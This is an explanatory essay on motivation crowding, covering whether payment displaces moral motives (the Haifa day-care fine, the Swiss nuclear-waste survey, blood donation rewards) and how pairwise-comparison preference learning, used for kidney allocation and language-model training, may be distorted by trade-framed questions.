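# How offering payment changes moral choices, and what this means for learning values from trades

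## Payment, moral motives and learning from comparisons

Motivation crowding is the idea that paying people for something they would have done out of kindness or duty can weaken that motive. Economists and psychologists have argued about it since around 1970. For example, many people would help a stranger load a sofa into a van without being paid. If the stranger offers fifty cents, the favour becomes a badly paid job, so it is unclear whether the offer makes people more or less likely to help.

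Heyman and Ariely (2004), in *Effort for Payment*, put this case to 614 students at Berkeley and MIT and asked how likely the average student would be to help. They reported that students expected less help for fifty cents than when the question didn't mention payment. Their figures call for caution because Bauer and Ariely (2021), in *Expression of Concern*, warned of uncertainty about the paper's statistical tests and its approach to the data. Imada, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help, Yet More So for Cash*, ran a much larger replication, which is a safer guide. They gave the scenario to 2,203 Americans, each of whom read one version and rated the chance of help from 1 to 11. The average rating was 3.63 for fifty cents, about two and a half points lower than when pay wasn't mentioned, and 7.15 for five dollars, the highest of the three.

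The same team then had 999 British participants rate every version. This time fifty cents came out very slightly ahead of no mention of pay. Presumably people who see the versions together notice that fifty cents is more than nothing, although the two samples also differed in nationality and recruitment. Both studies collected people's guesses about how others would behave, which are weaker evidence of the effect of money than observations of actual behavior.

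### What a payment does to a motive

The price effect is people's tendency to do more of what they are paid to do and less of what costs them money. Crowding out occurs when a payment or fine weakens a person's other motives for an act, and crowding in occurs when it strengthens them. Both terms describe changes in motives, not in the total amount of the behaviour.

Payment can weaken a person's moral motive and still make her more willing to help, as an invented example shows. Suppose a passer-by's goodwill is worth $4 to her, meaning that she will help with the sofa if she values the bother at less than $4. The owner offers $3. If her goodwill stays the same, she will now put up with $7 of bother. But suppose that any offer of money reduces her goodwill by $1. Her $3 of remaining goodwill and $3 of pay then add up to $6, so she is more willing to help than before, even though her moral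 motive has shrunk by a quarter. If the owner offers only fifty cents, the same loss leaves her at $3.50, below the original $4, and the owner would have done better to offer nothing.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, give this reasoning a general form. Leaving out any material return from the act itself, the pull towards acting under a payment *s* is

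pull = s + v(1 + c + m·s)

Here *v* is the strength of the person's other motives when nobody pays, *c* is the change that the mere presence of a payment makes to them, and *m* is the further change for each extra unit paid. The passer-by has *v* = 4, *c* = −0.25 and *m* = 0. Economists usually assume that *c* and *m* are both zero, so that a payment adds to any existing moral motive without changing it. Crowding out makes the total effect of the payment smaller than its direct effect on costs and benefits. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call crowding out "strong" when the total effect is negative, so that paying produces less of the act.

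In an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala, 192 German students could contribute to a project that benefited the whole group. A student who cared only about her own earnings would have contributed 25 units. The average was 37, so about 12 units came from something other than self-interest. The experimenters then offered a large bonus to the highest contributor, which raised the purely selfish contribution to 50. Students gave 53. Total contributions rose by 16 units, but the part that self-interest could not explain fell from 12 to 3. The bonus would please an organiser who wanted a bigger project, but it might worry one who wanted students' public spirit to last after the bonus ended. This measure of public spirit is calculated by subtracting a theoretical prediction from what students gave, so it is only as good as the prediction.

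Stories of strong crowding out are easy to find but harder to interpret. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes relay one from the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked in the Executive Office of the President in the early 1950s. Friday meetings often ran over into Saturday, and nobody minded. After the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, the Saturday meetings "virtually disappeared". The staff may have stopped feeling important, but the order also made the meetings expensive, which gave whoever called them a reason to stop.

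### Learning values from comparisons

A separate line of research, preference learning, fits a numerical model of what people value to the choices they make or report, often so that a machine can act on those values. The data usually come from pairwise comparisons, in which a person says which of two options they prefer. Most people find it easier to say that A is better than B than to rate A on a scale of one to a hundred.

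The standard way of turning such answers into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a score, written *u*, and makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 0.5. If A's score is one point higher, the chance is about 0.73, and if it is two points higher, about 0.88. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the chance. The analyst observes the choices and looks for the scores that make them most probable.

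Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, work through an example with three patients who need kidneys. Suppose 100 people judge each pair, and they pick patient *a* over *b* 63 times, *a* over *c* 72 times and *b* over *c* 58 times. The fitted scores are 0 for *a*, −0.56 for *b* and −0.92 for *c*. (The paper uses an equivalent form of the model, in which these scores appear as 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40.) With these scores, the formula predicts 64, 71 and 59 choices out of 100. The predictions are close but not exact, because the model has only two free score differences to fit three percentages.

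The score measures how reliably people choose one option over another, not how much better they think it is. If nearly everyone preferred an option that was only slightly better, the model would still score the two far apart. Freedman and colleagues found that their top patient profile scored more than four times as high as the runner-up in the paper's form of the model, but they warned that this did not make saving the first patient four times as important.

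Developers of language models use the same method. A judge sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. The developer fits scores to many thousands of these picks, then trains the model towards responses that score well. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe pairwise comparison as a dominant method for this purpose and list other uses, such as dividing food among food banks.

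Kidney allocation is the most concretely worked-out case. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another, and an algorithm finds the swaps. Freedman and colleagues recruited 289 people online and showed each of them all 28 pairings of eight invented patients, who differed in age, drinking habits and history of skin cancer. Respondents chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission in 6.4%. The team fitted scores to these choices and used them only to break ties between sets of swaps that helped equally many patients. Even so, in simulations the most favoured kind of patient got a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order made almost no difference. This suggests that tie-breaking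 depends mainly on the order of the scores, but it doesn't show that the gaps between them are accurate enough for other uses. The team presented the method as a proof of concept and advised against using its scores in a real exchange.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States, ran a similar exercise in early 2022. It invited the transplant community to compare pairs of patient attributes, such as medical urgency and time spent waiting. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports answers from 431 people. Medical urgency ranked highest, and having a patient close to the donor hospital ranked lowest. The exercise used the Analytic Hierarchy Process rather than Bradley-Terry, so people also rated how much more important one attribute was than the other, on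 a scale from 1 to 9. About 65% of the participants were transplant hospital professionals and 10% were patients, so the weights may not represent the public's values. Minutes from OPTN (2025) describe a later "values prioritization exercise" behind proposed rules for patients who need more than one organ. The committee ranked severity of illness and access to a transplant above long-term survival after the operation, and its chair said that these values drove the order of priority.

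All of these methods make assumptions about the people answering. Pooling everyone's choices into one set of scores assumes that their values are largely similar, which *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) questions because respondents disagreed a good deal. Individuals also answer inconsistently. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gave the same participants some kidney comparisons more than once and linked changes of answer to response time and, more strongly, to how hard people found the choice.

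### Four things called trades

Researchers use the word "trade" for at least four arrangements, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

A real payment for an act changes what a person gains or loses by doing it. Examples are the fine that day-care centres in Haifa charged parents for collecting children late and a gift card for donating blood. Researchers can count late parents or units of blood with and without the payment. The sofa surveys don't provide this kind of evidence, because the fifty cents was hypothetical.

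A price list is a series of choices at rising prices, one of which the experimenter draws at random and carries out. A participant might say whether she would let the experimenter cancel a $20 donation to a food bank in return for $1, then $2, and so on. Her price is the amount at which she switches from no to yes. Because any of her choices may be carried out, she has nothing to gain by misstating it. But every choice offers money, so if the mention of money itself alters her motives, the list contains no answer given without money to compare with the others.

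In a hypothetical choice between a moral good and money, nobody pays and nothing happens as a result. A survey might ask whether a city should spend $2 million on a road crossing that would save one life or return the money to taxpayers. A model fitted to enough such answers gives an exchange rate, the amount of one good that the model treats as equal in value to one unit of another. If one life adds 3 points to an option's score and each million dollars adds half a point, the rate is $6 million a life. The model gives a rate even if no respondent thinks of lives as having a price. Some respondents find the question itself offensive, a reaction that psychologists study under the name of taboo trade-offs.

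The remaining arrangement is a choice between two moral goods, with no money involved. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), interviewers asked participants which features of a kidney patient mattered morally, then built a pair of patients who differed on only two of those features, with one feature favouring each patient. Such choices can be hard even without money. Flanigan and Si contrast a person choosing between her mother and a thousand strangers with one choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. Both may lack a settled preference, the first because strong reasons conflict and the second because she does not care, but a question that forces an answer records a preference in both cases.

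A trade-framed comparison is a pairwise comparison that asks a person or a language model to give up a moral good for money or for another good. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), for instance, is about how far AI and human judgments align in kidney allocation. A language model has no living expenses, so evidence about its trades comes mostly from hypothetical questions, and findings about how cash affects human motives do not automatically apply to it.

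### Two disputes

Researchers have long disputed whether payment displaces, or "crowds out", moral motives. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review that draws heavily on research into blood donation, favours payment. It reports that studies with discouraging results tend to rely on what people say they would do, while studies of actual behaviour tend to find that rewards produce more of the act. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty economic experiments and found that crowding out was common and crowding in less so. Experiments of that kind normally use real stakes, so crowding out can't be only an artefact of asking people what they would do. However, the participants knew they were in a study, and the experiments used games about sharing and cooperation, where people have a moral motive that payment could displace. The two reviews also address partly different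 questions. *Incentives for prosocial activities* mainly asks whether payment increases the total, while Bowles and Polanía-Reyes ask whether the total rises by as much as the payment alone would predict. The German students who gave 53 units are evidence for both reviews.

The other dispute is whether answers to trade-framed questions misrepresent people's moral values. Defenders of the questions can say that hospitals and governments make these trades every day, and that asking people about them is better than guessing. Critics can answer that a person who treats a promise or a life as outside the market will still tick a box when a survey makes her, and that the fitted model then assigns her an exchange rate she would reject. Evidence that money changes why people act does not settle this, because it does not necessarily show that mentioning money changes how they answer. The sofa ratings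 give some evidence that it does, since a hypothetical payment of fifty cents was enough to lower them, but the effect was fragile and disappeared when respondents saw all the versions together.

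## The case that a price displaces a moral motive

The best-known evidence from actual behaviour, rather than guesses like the sofa ratings, concerns parents who collected their children late from day care. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that lateness increased after centres in Haifa, Israel, introduced a small fine for it. In a Swiss survey that is nearly as famous, an offer of money halved support for hosting a nuclear waste repository. Other researchers have since found fines that worked as intended.

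### The Haifa fine

The experiment ran for 20 weeks between January and June 1998, in ten private centres in one part of the city. The centres closed at 4 p.m. When a parent was late, a teacher had to wait with the child, though parents rarely came after 4:30. The contract parents signed stated the closing time but no consequence for missing it.

Gneezy and Rustichini counted late arrivals for the first four weeks. They then picked six centres at random to introduce a fine and kept the other four as controls. From week 5 to week 16, the six centres charged 10 shekels for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Parents learned of the fine from a short notice on the bulletin board, which gave no reason except that some parents had been coming late. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine, again by a notice and without explanation, and the researchers kept counting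 for four more weeks.

The fine was ten shekels, or about $2.70. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine would have bought 30 to 40 minutes of babysitting, which is about the longest that parents usually kept a teacher waiting. The fine for illegal parking was much higher, at 75 shekels. A parent who was 11 minutes late paid the same as one who was 30 minutes late. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill and the owner kept the money, so the teacher who stayed late got nothing extra.

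The paper gives the average number of late arrivals per week at each centre. Averaged across centres, the figures are:

| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals rose by 8.4 a week in the fined centres and fell by 0.8 in the controls. If the fined centres would otherwise have seen the same decline, the fine added about 9.2 late arrivals a week at each. These centres had about 34 children each, so late pick-ups rose from roughly one in twenty to one in ten, and most parents still came on time.

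Lateness did not climb further after the fine was removed, although the last column might suggest it did. The fined centres averaged 12.3 late arrivals a week in the first four weeks of the fine, 17.6 in the next four and 19.5 in the last four. The average after the fine ended was 18.7, slightly lower than in those last four weeks, but the difference isn't statistically significant. So parents took several weeks to respond to the fine, and they did not return to their earlier punctuality when it was removed.

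Ten centres is a small sample, but luck is a poor explanation for the results. Each of the six fined centres gained at least five late arrivals a week, while no control centre gained as many as one. There are 210 ways to pick six centres out of ten, so if the fine had made no difference, the random draw had a 1 in 210 chance of picking exactly the six where lateness was going to rise most.

These centres were all in one neighbourhood and all charged the same fine, so the experiment can't show how parents elsewhere would react or how a 50-shekel fine would have worked. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness. They noted that many American centres charge much more, in proportion to the delay, and seem to have few late parents. They had recruited twelve centres but dropped two because the records were incomplete.

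The price effect of a fine should reduce lateness, so something else must have outweighed it. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had thought of the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and that the fine turned it into a service they could buy, which would be strong crowding out. Alternatively, they suggested, parents might have learned that nothing worse than a small fine would happen to them. They said their data could not refute either explanation.

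They had further evidence that merely mentioning a price can matter. In a separate experiment, they paid people a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. They also promised some participants a tenth of a shekel, one shekel or three shekels for each correct answer. The group promised a tenth of a shekel did worst, even compared with people who had heard nothing about extra pay, so a tiny payment was again worse than none, as with the fifty cents for the sofa. But taking an IQ test isn't a moral act, so this result is more about effort than conscience.

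### Doubts about the records, and a second study

The economist Ariel Rubinstein (2005) questioned in *Discussion of 'BEHAVIORAL ECONOMICS'* whether the Haifa counts were reliable. He found it hard to believe that the experiment had gone as described in a country where, he said, people rarely enforce rules. In passages that the economics site Econlib quoted, he complained that nobody had tried to control the accuracy of the research assistant's records and that he couldn't speak to the teachers.

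Careless counting would normally blur the difference between the two groups rather than create one. But the fine could have made the records more complete, because a centre that charges for lateness has more reason to write down every late parent than one that doesn't. Some of the recorded rise in lateness would then come from better recording. Staff already noted the names of late parents before the fine, which limits how much of the rise this could explain. The counts also stayed high after the fine ended, although staff may have kept up the habit of recording more carefully.

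Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, partly answered these doubts. They repeated the experiment for 18 weeks in ten centres, six with a fine and four without. At Rubinstein's suggestion, they got the managers' permission for him to phone and ask about the study. One of the researchers also interviewed some parents, who said that the centres did collect the fines. The association to which the centres belonged advised managers to charge either 10 shekels or nothing, so the researchers did not invent the amount.

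Lateness rose in the six centres that introduced a fine and held steady in the control centres. Lateness rose again when the fine ended, and this time the increase was statistically significant. This second rise fits the idea that parents had come to see lateness as something they could buy, since its price had just dropped to zero. If guilt had returned when the fine was cancelled, lateness should have fallen.

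The new study also recorded each family's lateness separately. Families who were often late in the first weeks tended to remain so, and in the centres that introduced a fine, their lateness increased the most. This fits poorly with the usual explanation, that the fine relieves conscientious parents of their guilt and they start arriving late. If that were right, much of the increase should come from families who had been punctual.

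The finding is still consistent with crowding out. Suppose one parent works across town and would like to be late four days a week, but she limits herself to two because she feels guilty. Another works next door and has a reason to be late perhaps once a month. If the fine removes both parents' guilt, the first will be late four days a week instead of two, while the second will hardly change because she rarely has a reason to be late. How often a parent is late depends on her circumstances as well as her conscience, and the study did not measure either one separately.

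Gneezy and Rustichini reported that lateness increased more among families who were already often late, but not how much more. The difference could be arithmetic, because if every family had doubled its lateness, the families who started highest would have shown the largest increase. But some families will have been counted as often late only because they had a difficult first month, and they should have improved afterwards, which would have made the group's increase smaller. So the pattern is probably real. It is evidence against the view that the fine corrupted a scrupulous majority, but it doesn't show whether the habitual latecomers lost a moral restraint or, as the rival explanation has it, a fear of something worse than a fine.

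Laboratory experiments also suggest that a fall in cooperation that outlasts an incentive can begin with the people who offered the incentive. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports eight experiments in which one participant offered a wage and another chose how hard to work. Incentive contracts lowered voluntary cooperation even after the experimenters had abolished them, but most of the drop came from lower wage offers. Workers responded to a generous wage much as they had before. In the day-care centres, nobody measured whether teachers became less friendly to parents once the fine was in place.

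### Compensation for nuclear waste

The Swiss result came from a survey that the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee ran in spring 1993 and published in 1997 as *The Cost of Price Incentives*. They asked people in a region under consideration for a nuclear waste repository whether they would permit one in their own community. According to Frey and Jegen's *Motivation Crowding Theory* (2000), 50.8% said yes, 44.9% said no and 4.3% didn't care where the facility went.

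The interviewers then asked the question again, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident of the host community. They told 117 respondents that the compensation would be 2,500 francs per person per year, 102 that it would be 5,000 francs and 86 that it would be 7,500 francs. These were large offers, since the median household income in the sample was 5,250 francs a month. Support fell from about 155 of the 305 respondents to 75, or 24.6%. The size of the offer made no significant difference.

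Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports a second sample of 206 residents, in which support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. In percentage points, this drop was about half as large as the famous one.

Frey and Jegen think the payment crowded out civic duty, so that people who would have accepted the repository because it had to go somewhere were no longer willing once they were offered money. The survey couldn't measure this motive directly, and respondents may have inferred from the second question that the site was dangerous, since the government was offering thousands of francs a year.

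No one received any money, and no one's answer put a repository in their village, so the survey is weaker evidence than the Haifa fine about how payment affects behaviour. Some of the 50.8% who said yes to an unpaid repository may have been stating a civic ideal that they would not have acted on. But the survey is also the closest of the classic crowding results to preference learning, because both rely on what people say about options they will never face.

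The Bradley-Terry model shows how misleading such answers could be. If we treat each answer as a choice between accepting and refusing the repository, and count everything except a yes as a refusal, accepting scores practically the same as refusing at 50.8% support (0.03 points higher) and 1.12 points lower at 24.6%. A model that always gives money a positive value can't fit both figures, because it predicts that compensation will raise support. To fit them, a model would have to give the offer of compensation a negative value.

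An analyst who asked only the version with money would conclude that a quarter of residents were willing to have the repository, and would miss that half of the sample were willing when no money was offered. Because about as many accepted at each of the three sums, she might also conclude that residents cared little about money.

Offering fifty cents did not lower the sofa ratings when people saw every version, but the Swiss respondents' support fell sharply even though they answered both versions of the survey. This difference is hard to explain. Perhaps people find it easier to disregard a payment for a favour to a stranger than one for a public burden in their own village. The order may also matter, because the Swiss respondents heard the unpaid version first and may have felt that the second question put a price on a principle they had just stated.

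Results from later siting studies are mixed. Frey and Jegen describe a survey by Oberholzer-Gee and Howard Kunreuther of 509 township supervisors in Pennsylvania, where a developer was looking for a place to store radioactive waste. Tripling the cash offer reduced the supervisors' willingness to support the project by 11 percentage points. This drop appears only after a statistical adjustment for the extra public support that the supervisors expected the money to bring, whereas the Swiss drop appeared in the raw data.

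In a randomised choice experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that the prospect of a waste repository nearby made people less willing to accept nuclear power, which suggests that some of them wanted the electricity as long as others took the waste. Economic incentives reduced this free riding. This result is more favourable to payment than the Swiss survey's, but it is not a failed replication, because the experiment measured acceptance of nuclear power and the survey measured willingness to host the site.

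Frey and Jegen also report evidence of what people did, from a study of Swiss volunteers by Frey and Lorenz Goette. Volunteers who received larger payments worked more hours, but receiving any payment was associated with about four hours less work. At the median payment, the net effect was fewer hours. This matches the passer-by's arithmetic in the sofa example. Organisations decide which volunteers to pay, so paid and unpaid volunteers may have differed from the start, although Frey and Jegen say the result holds when the analysis allows for this.

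### A French town where the fine worked

Asnières-sur-Seine, a town of about 83,000 people near Paris, began charging late parents at its 32 children's leisure centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, counted 1,156 late pick-ups that year, or about 96 a month. They estimated 159 a month for 2012, so late pick-ups fell by almost 40%.

The fine was very different from the one in Haifa. It rose with the length of the delay and with family income, from €1 per quarter of an hour for the poorest families to €10 for the richest. A couple with two children, both working full time at the minimum wage, would pay €12 for an hour, more than either earned in an hour. The group that designed the scheme wanted lateness to cost more than the going rate for a nanny. A first delay of up to 15 minutes was free, but a second one triggered a charge for both. The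 town also warned that it could exclude the children of persistent offenders, though it had never done so.

Parents also heard about the plan differently than those in Haifa did. A working group of parents, centre directors, councillors and officials spent a year on it. The letter to families mentioned the cost to the town but put more weight on the disruption to the staff's family lives. The mayor told the council about a parent who came an hour late after being seen shopping at a Monoprix supermarket and did not even apologise. In Haifa, parents got a few lines on a bulletin board that did not mention the teachers.

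The town had no control group, so anything else that changed between 2012 and 2013 could have contributed to the fall. Only 11 of the 32 centres had kept complete records for 2012, and Deschamps and Pénin scaled these up to estimate the total. At those 11 centres, where no scaling was needed, late pick-ups between January and May fell by 42%, from 271 in 2012 to 157 in 2013. Seven centres improved, one stayed the same and three got worse. The three that got worse had reported few late parents in 2012, possibly because they hadn't been writing them all down. Record-keeping became stricter in 2013, when directors had to get a signature from everyone who came late, so the true fall may have been larger than recorded.

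Lateness was also much rarer among the French parents before the fine. Deschamps and Pénin put it at 0.6% of pick-ups, against about 5% in the Haifa centres, and the fine affected a small group of parents.

Neither study shows which feature of its fine mattered. All six Haifa centres charged the same amount after the same abrupt notice, and all the French centres had the same mix of higher charges, consultation and threats. Adding more centres of either kind would make the average effect more certain but wouldn't separate the causes. To separate them, a researcher would have to assign some centres a large fine with only a notice and others a small fine with a year of meetings. Deschamps and Pénin acknowledge that they can't measure the monetary and social parts of the French scheme separately. Their results do show that a fine for this offence need not backfire.

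### Tests by survey and in the laboratory

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues turned the Haifa day-care experiment into an online survey, asking workers on Amazon's MTurk platform how they would behave in that situation. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and their answers did not show the change in moral attitudes that Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. When the imagined fine was removed, respondents went back to their earlier answers. A parallel survey about reporting income for tax gave similar results.

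This challenges the explanation for the Haifa results more than the counts themselves. Parents in Haifa responded over weeks, as they found out what lateness now cost and perhaps saw other parents coming late too, whereas survey respondents answer within minutes. People who read about a fine may also reason that fines are meant to deter, and answer accordingly. But anyone who dismisses these answers as hypothetical must also discount the Swiss survey. Together, the two surveys show that mentioning money can push stated choices in either direction.

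In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid participants real money for agreeing to do real work. Participants who broke the agreement kept the money, and a partner had to do extra work. One group faced no fine for this. The other two had to pay the partner a fine, which was low compared with the extra work in one group and proportionate to it in the other. On average, all three groups did the same amount of work.

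That average combined two opposite reactions. Participants who cared more about other people's payoffs, which the researchers had measured, did less of the promised work when there was a fine, and those who cared mainly about themselves did more. In a fourth group, the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so that nobody could regard it as buying the partner's time. There, the fine made the more caring participants more likely to keep the agreement. Kornhauser and colleagues therefore regard the experiment as support for Gneezy and Rustichini, even though fines didn't increase breaches overall.

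Their fourth group complicates the Haifa result. The parents' money went to the owner of the centre, but it was the teacher who had to stay late. Parents who thought of the centre as a single business could feel that they had paid for the extra time, while those who thought of the teacher as a separate person would have compensated the wrong one. The crowding out among caring participants is also hard to reconcile with the second day-care study, where lateness rose most among families who were already often late, although frequent lateness is a poor measure of how much a parent cares about teachers.

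*Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024) found a similar split in a preregistered online experiment. Participants could take money from another player, and in some rounds they paid a fixed fine if they took any. The fine made people take money less often, but those who did took more, and the total taken did not change significantly. With the fine, participants also expected fewer people to take money and considered taking a large amount more acceptable.

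Players could be taking some of the extra points to make up for the fine, not because their morals have weakened. Suppose that a player has 200 points, her partner has 800 and she wants an equal split. Without a fine she takes 300, and both end with 500. With a fine of 100 she has to take 350 for both to end with 450, so she takes more without being any less fair. Teixeira controlled for this by comparing the round with the fine to one in which she starts with 100 points and there is no fine. Taking 350 leads to the same result in both, so if she takes more when there is a fine, the difference can't be due to the points it costs her.

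Teixeira also tested a fee of the same size, which players paid before taking money instead of after. The fee reduced the total taken because it stopped more people from taking anything, though those who still took money increased their takings about as much as under the fine. This is a reason to measure how long parents are late as well as how many are late. A flat charge like Haifa's gives a parent who is already ten minutes late no reason to hurry, but Gneezy and Rustichini reported only the number of late parents. In Asnières, where the charge rose with every quarter of an hour, the average delay at the 11 centres fell from 14 minutes to just under 13.

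## The case that payment adds to moral motives: blood and plasma

The strongest evidence that payment can make a moral act more common comes from blood donation, which is also where the modern argument against payment began. Economists have counted actual donations at thousands of blood drives instead of relying on hypothetical answers. Almost every reward they studied brought in more blood. It is harder to establish how the rewards affected donors' reasons for giving.

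### Titmuss on supply, safety and freedom

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared England, where donors gave blood without payment, with the United States, where blood banks bought much of theirs. He argued that the English system collected enough blood, supplied safer blood and left people free to give.

Titmuss argued that paying some people for blood discourages others from giving it, so a country that buys blood may end up short of it. The philosopher Peter Singer (1973) defended this argument with figures in *Altruism and Commerce*. Between 1961 and 1967, donations in England and Wales rose by 31% and kept up with demand. In the United States over the same years, commercial blood banks collected more, banks that relied mainly on unpaid donors collected less, and hospitals faced serious shortages. In New York, unpaid community donations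 fell from 20% of the supply in 1956 to 1% in 1966.

The number of unpaid donations in New York almost certainly fell along with their share, because the total supply would have had to grow twentyfold for that number to hold steady. But the figures can't show that payment was the reason. Britain also had a free National Health Service, and Singer accepted that a comparison between countries could not isolate one difference from the rest. *A fair exchange*, an article in favour of compensating kidney donors, also reports Gary Becker and Richard Posner's objection that the United States, with its paid donors, was collecting more blood per head.

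The safety argument was that a person who needs the money has a reason to hide an illness. Healy, in *Last Best Gifts*, writes that hepatitis was a chronic problem in the American blood supply of the time but almost absent from the English one. In 1973 the American government announced a policy of collecting whole blood only from volunteers. AIDS later seemed to prove Titmuss right. *Good Blood, Bad Blood, and the Market*, a 1986 reassessment, reports that more than half of Britain's severe haemophiliacs had caught the virus, almost certainly from imported blood products. Healy thinks the link between gifts and safety is less direct than Titmuss supposed, because it also depends on how the collecting organisations work. Ockenfels and Roth (2023), in *Consequences of Unpaid Blood Plasma Donations*, consider the worry reasonable for the 1970s, before laboratories could test blood for infections.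 The worry is about who comes forward, so it could be correct even if payment did not change existing donors' motives.

Titmuss also wrote that a market leaves would-be givers "coerced and constrained". The economist Kenneth Arrow replied that a market takes no option away, since anyone who wants to give blood for nothing still can. Singer agreed but thought Titmuss's real point was about attitudes. He quoted a machine operator who had answered Titmuss's survey of donors by saying that "You cant get blood from supermarkets and chaine stores" and that people had to come forward themselves. Singer thought she would have been less likely to give blood if shops did sell it, because her gift would no longer be the patient's only hope. That is plausible, but nobody asked her whether it was true. Nearly 80% of the survey's 3,800 answers expressed a strong sense of responsibility towards others,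 but this doesn't show how those donors would have reacted to a market.

Arrow and Singer also disagreed about what happens to altruism when people use it. Arrow saw it as a scarce resource that society shouldn't use up recklessly. If he was right, buying blood would save altruism for other purposes. Singer thought it was more like an ability that fades without exercise. He cited experiments in which people were more likely to stop for a woman with a broken-down car if they had just passed someone helping another driver.

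### A Swedish experiment

For decades, hardly anyone tested the supply claim directly. Mellström and Johannesson tested it in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008) with 262 students at Gothenburg University who had not given blood in the previous five years. They randomly assigned the students to three rooms and offered them all the health examination that Sweden requires of new donors, which involved a form, a blood pressure reading and a blood test. It took about half an hour, including a bus ride to the hospital. They offered no payment in the first room, 50 kronor (about $7) in the second, and in the third a choice between taking the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity.

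So the experiment measured willingness to take the examination. Students who took it found out about a month later whether they were suitable donors, and the results don't include how many went on to give blood. The table shows how many agreed to the examination.

| | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor or charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28 of 54 (52%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 26 of 49 (53%) |
| Men | 10 of 35 (29%) | 13 of 35 (37%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
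| Everyone | 38 of 89 (43%) | 28 of 85 (33%) | 39 of 88 (44%) |

Among women, the payment reduced acceptance by almost half, which is strong crowding out. The differences among men could be due to chance, as could the drop for the whole group (p = 0.19). The famous result therefore rests on 104 women. It is statistically significant in the raw counts (p = 0.02) but slightly weaker once the analysis adjusts for which faculty they came from (p = 0.06).

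Mellström and Johannesson had not predicted that men and women would differ, and splitting a sample into groups raises the chance of a false positive. Based on the counts in the table, the difference between the sexes' responses to payment is only just significant at the usual threshold. But the same pattern appeared among women in medicine, in economics and law, and in teacher training.

The effect of the charity option is harder to explain than the drop. Twenty of the 26 women who accepted in the room with that option gave the money away, but women in the payment room could also have donated their 50 kronor afterwards. If payment had only reduced their goodwill, the charity option should not have restored it. A wish to look generous fits the results better, especially as students who refused had to leave the room while the others stayed to fill in the form.

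Rewards that go to charity have also increased actual blood donations. Charness, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment at 344 blood drives in Granada, Spain, with 21,888 participants. When the organisers pledged a contribution to children in developing countries for each attempt to give blood, donation rates rose by about 5% on average.

### Gift cards at American blood drives

The economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim studied rewards on a much larger scale in *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), which analysed nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and added a field experiment. Drives with rewards collected more blood, and the increase was larger when the reward was worth more. The share of would-be donors found ineligible did not rise, which counts against Titmuss's fear about safety.

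However, "a substantial proportion" of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to nearby drives that offered no rewards. Suppose a drive that offers T-shirts gets 40 donors instead of the usual 30, but four of the extra ten would otherwise have gone to a church hall down the road. The drive gains ten donors, but the blood supply gains only six. More valuable rewards attracted more donors overall and also drew more away from other drives. A donor who switches drives gives the same amount of blood, so this movement isn't crowding out. But studying one drive at a time will make rewards look more effective than they are.

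The same team then ran an experiment with nearly 100,000 people, offering some of them gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 to give blood. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2011), in *Rewarding Altruism?*, reported that people who got an offer were more likely to donate, and that larger offers increased donations more. The offers also led people to bring others along, so counting only those who received an offer would understate the effect. However, part of the increase again came from donors who moved from other drives. After accounting for both, the cards still produced a statistically significant increase in donations.

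Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues (2012), in *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, ran a large experiment to encourage people in Argentina to give blood to strangers. Most blood there comes from patients' relatives and friends. Information, social incentives and the cheaper economic rewards did not increase donations. The more valuable rewards did, and donations rose with their value. The blood was no less safe or usable. This is good evidence for a price effect but a weak test of crowding out, because few people gave to strangers in the first place and so payment had little moral motive to displace.

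In a 2013 article in *Science*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim reviewed field studies from the United States, Argentina, Italy and Switzerland, including several of their own. Of the 19 rewards in these studies, 18 increased donations. Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?* quotes the review's finding that none of the 15 rewards with safety data had a detectable effect on safety.

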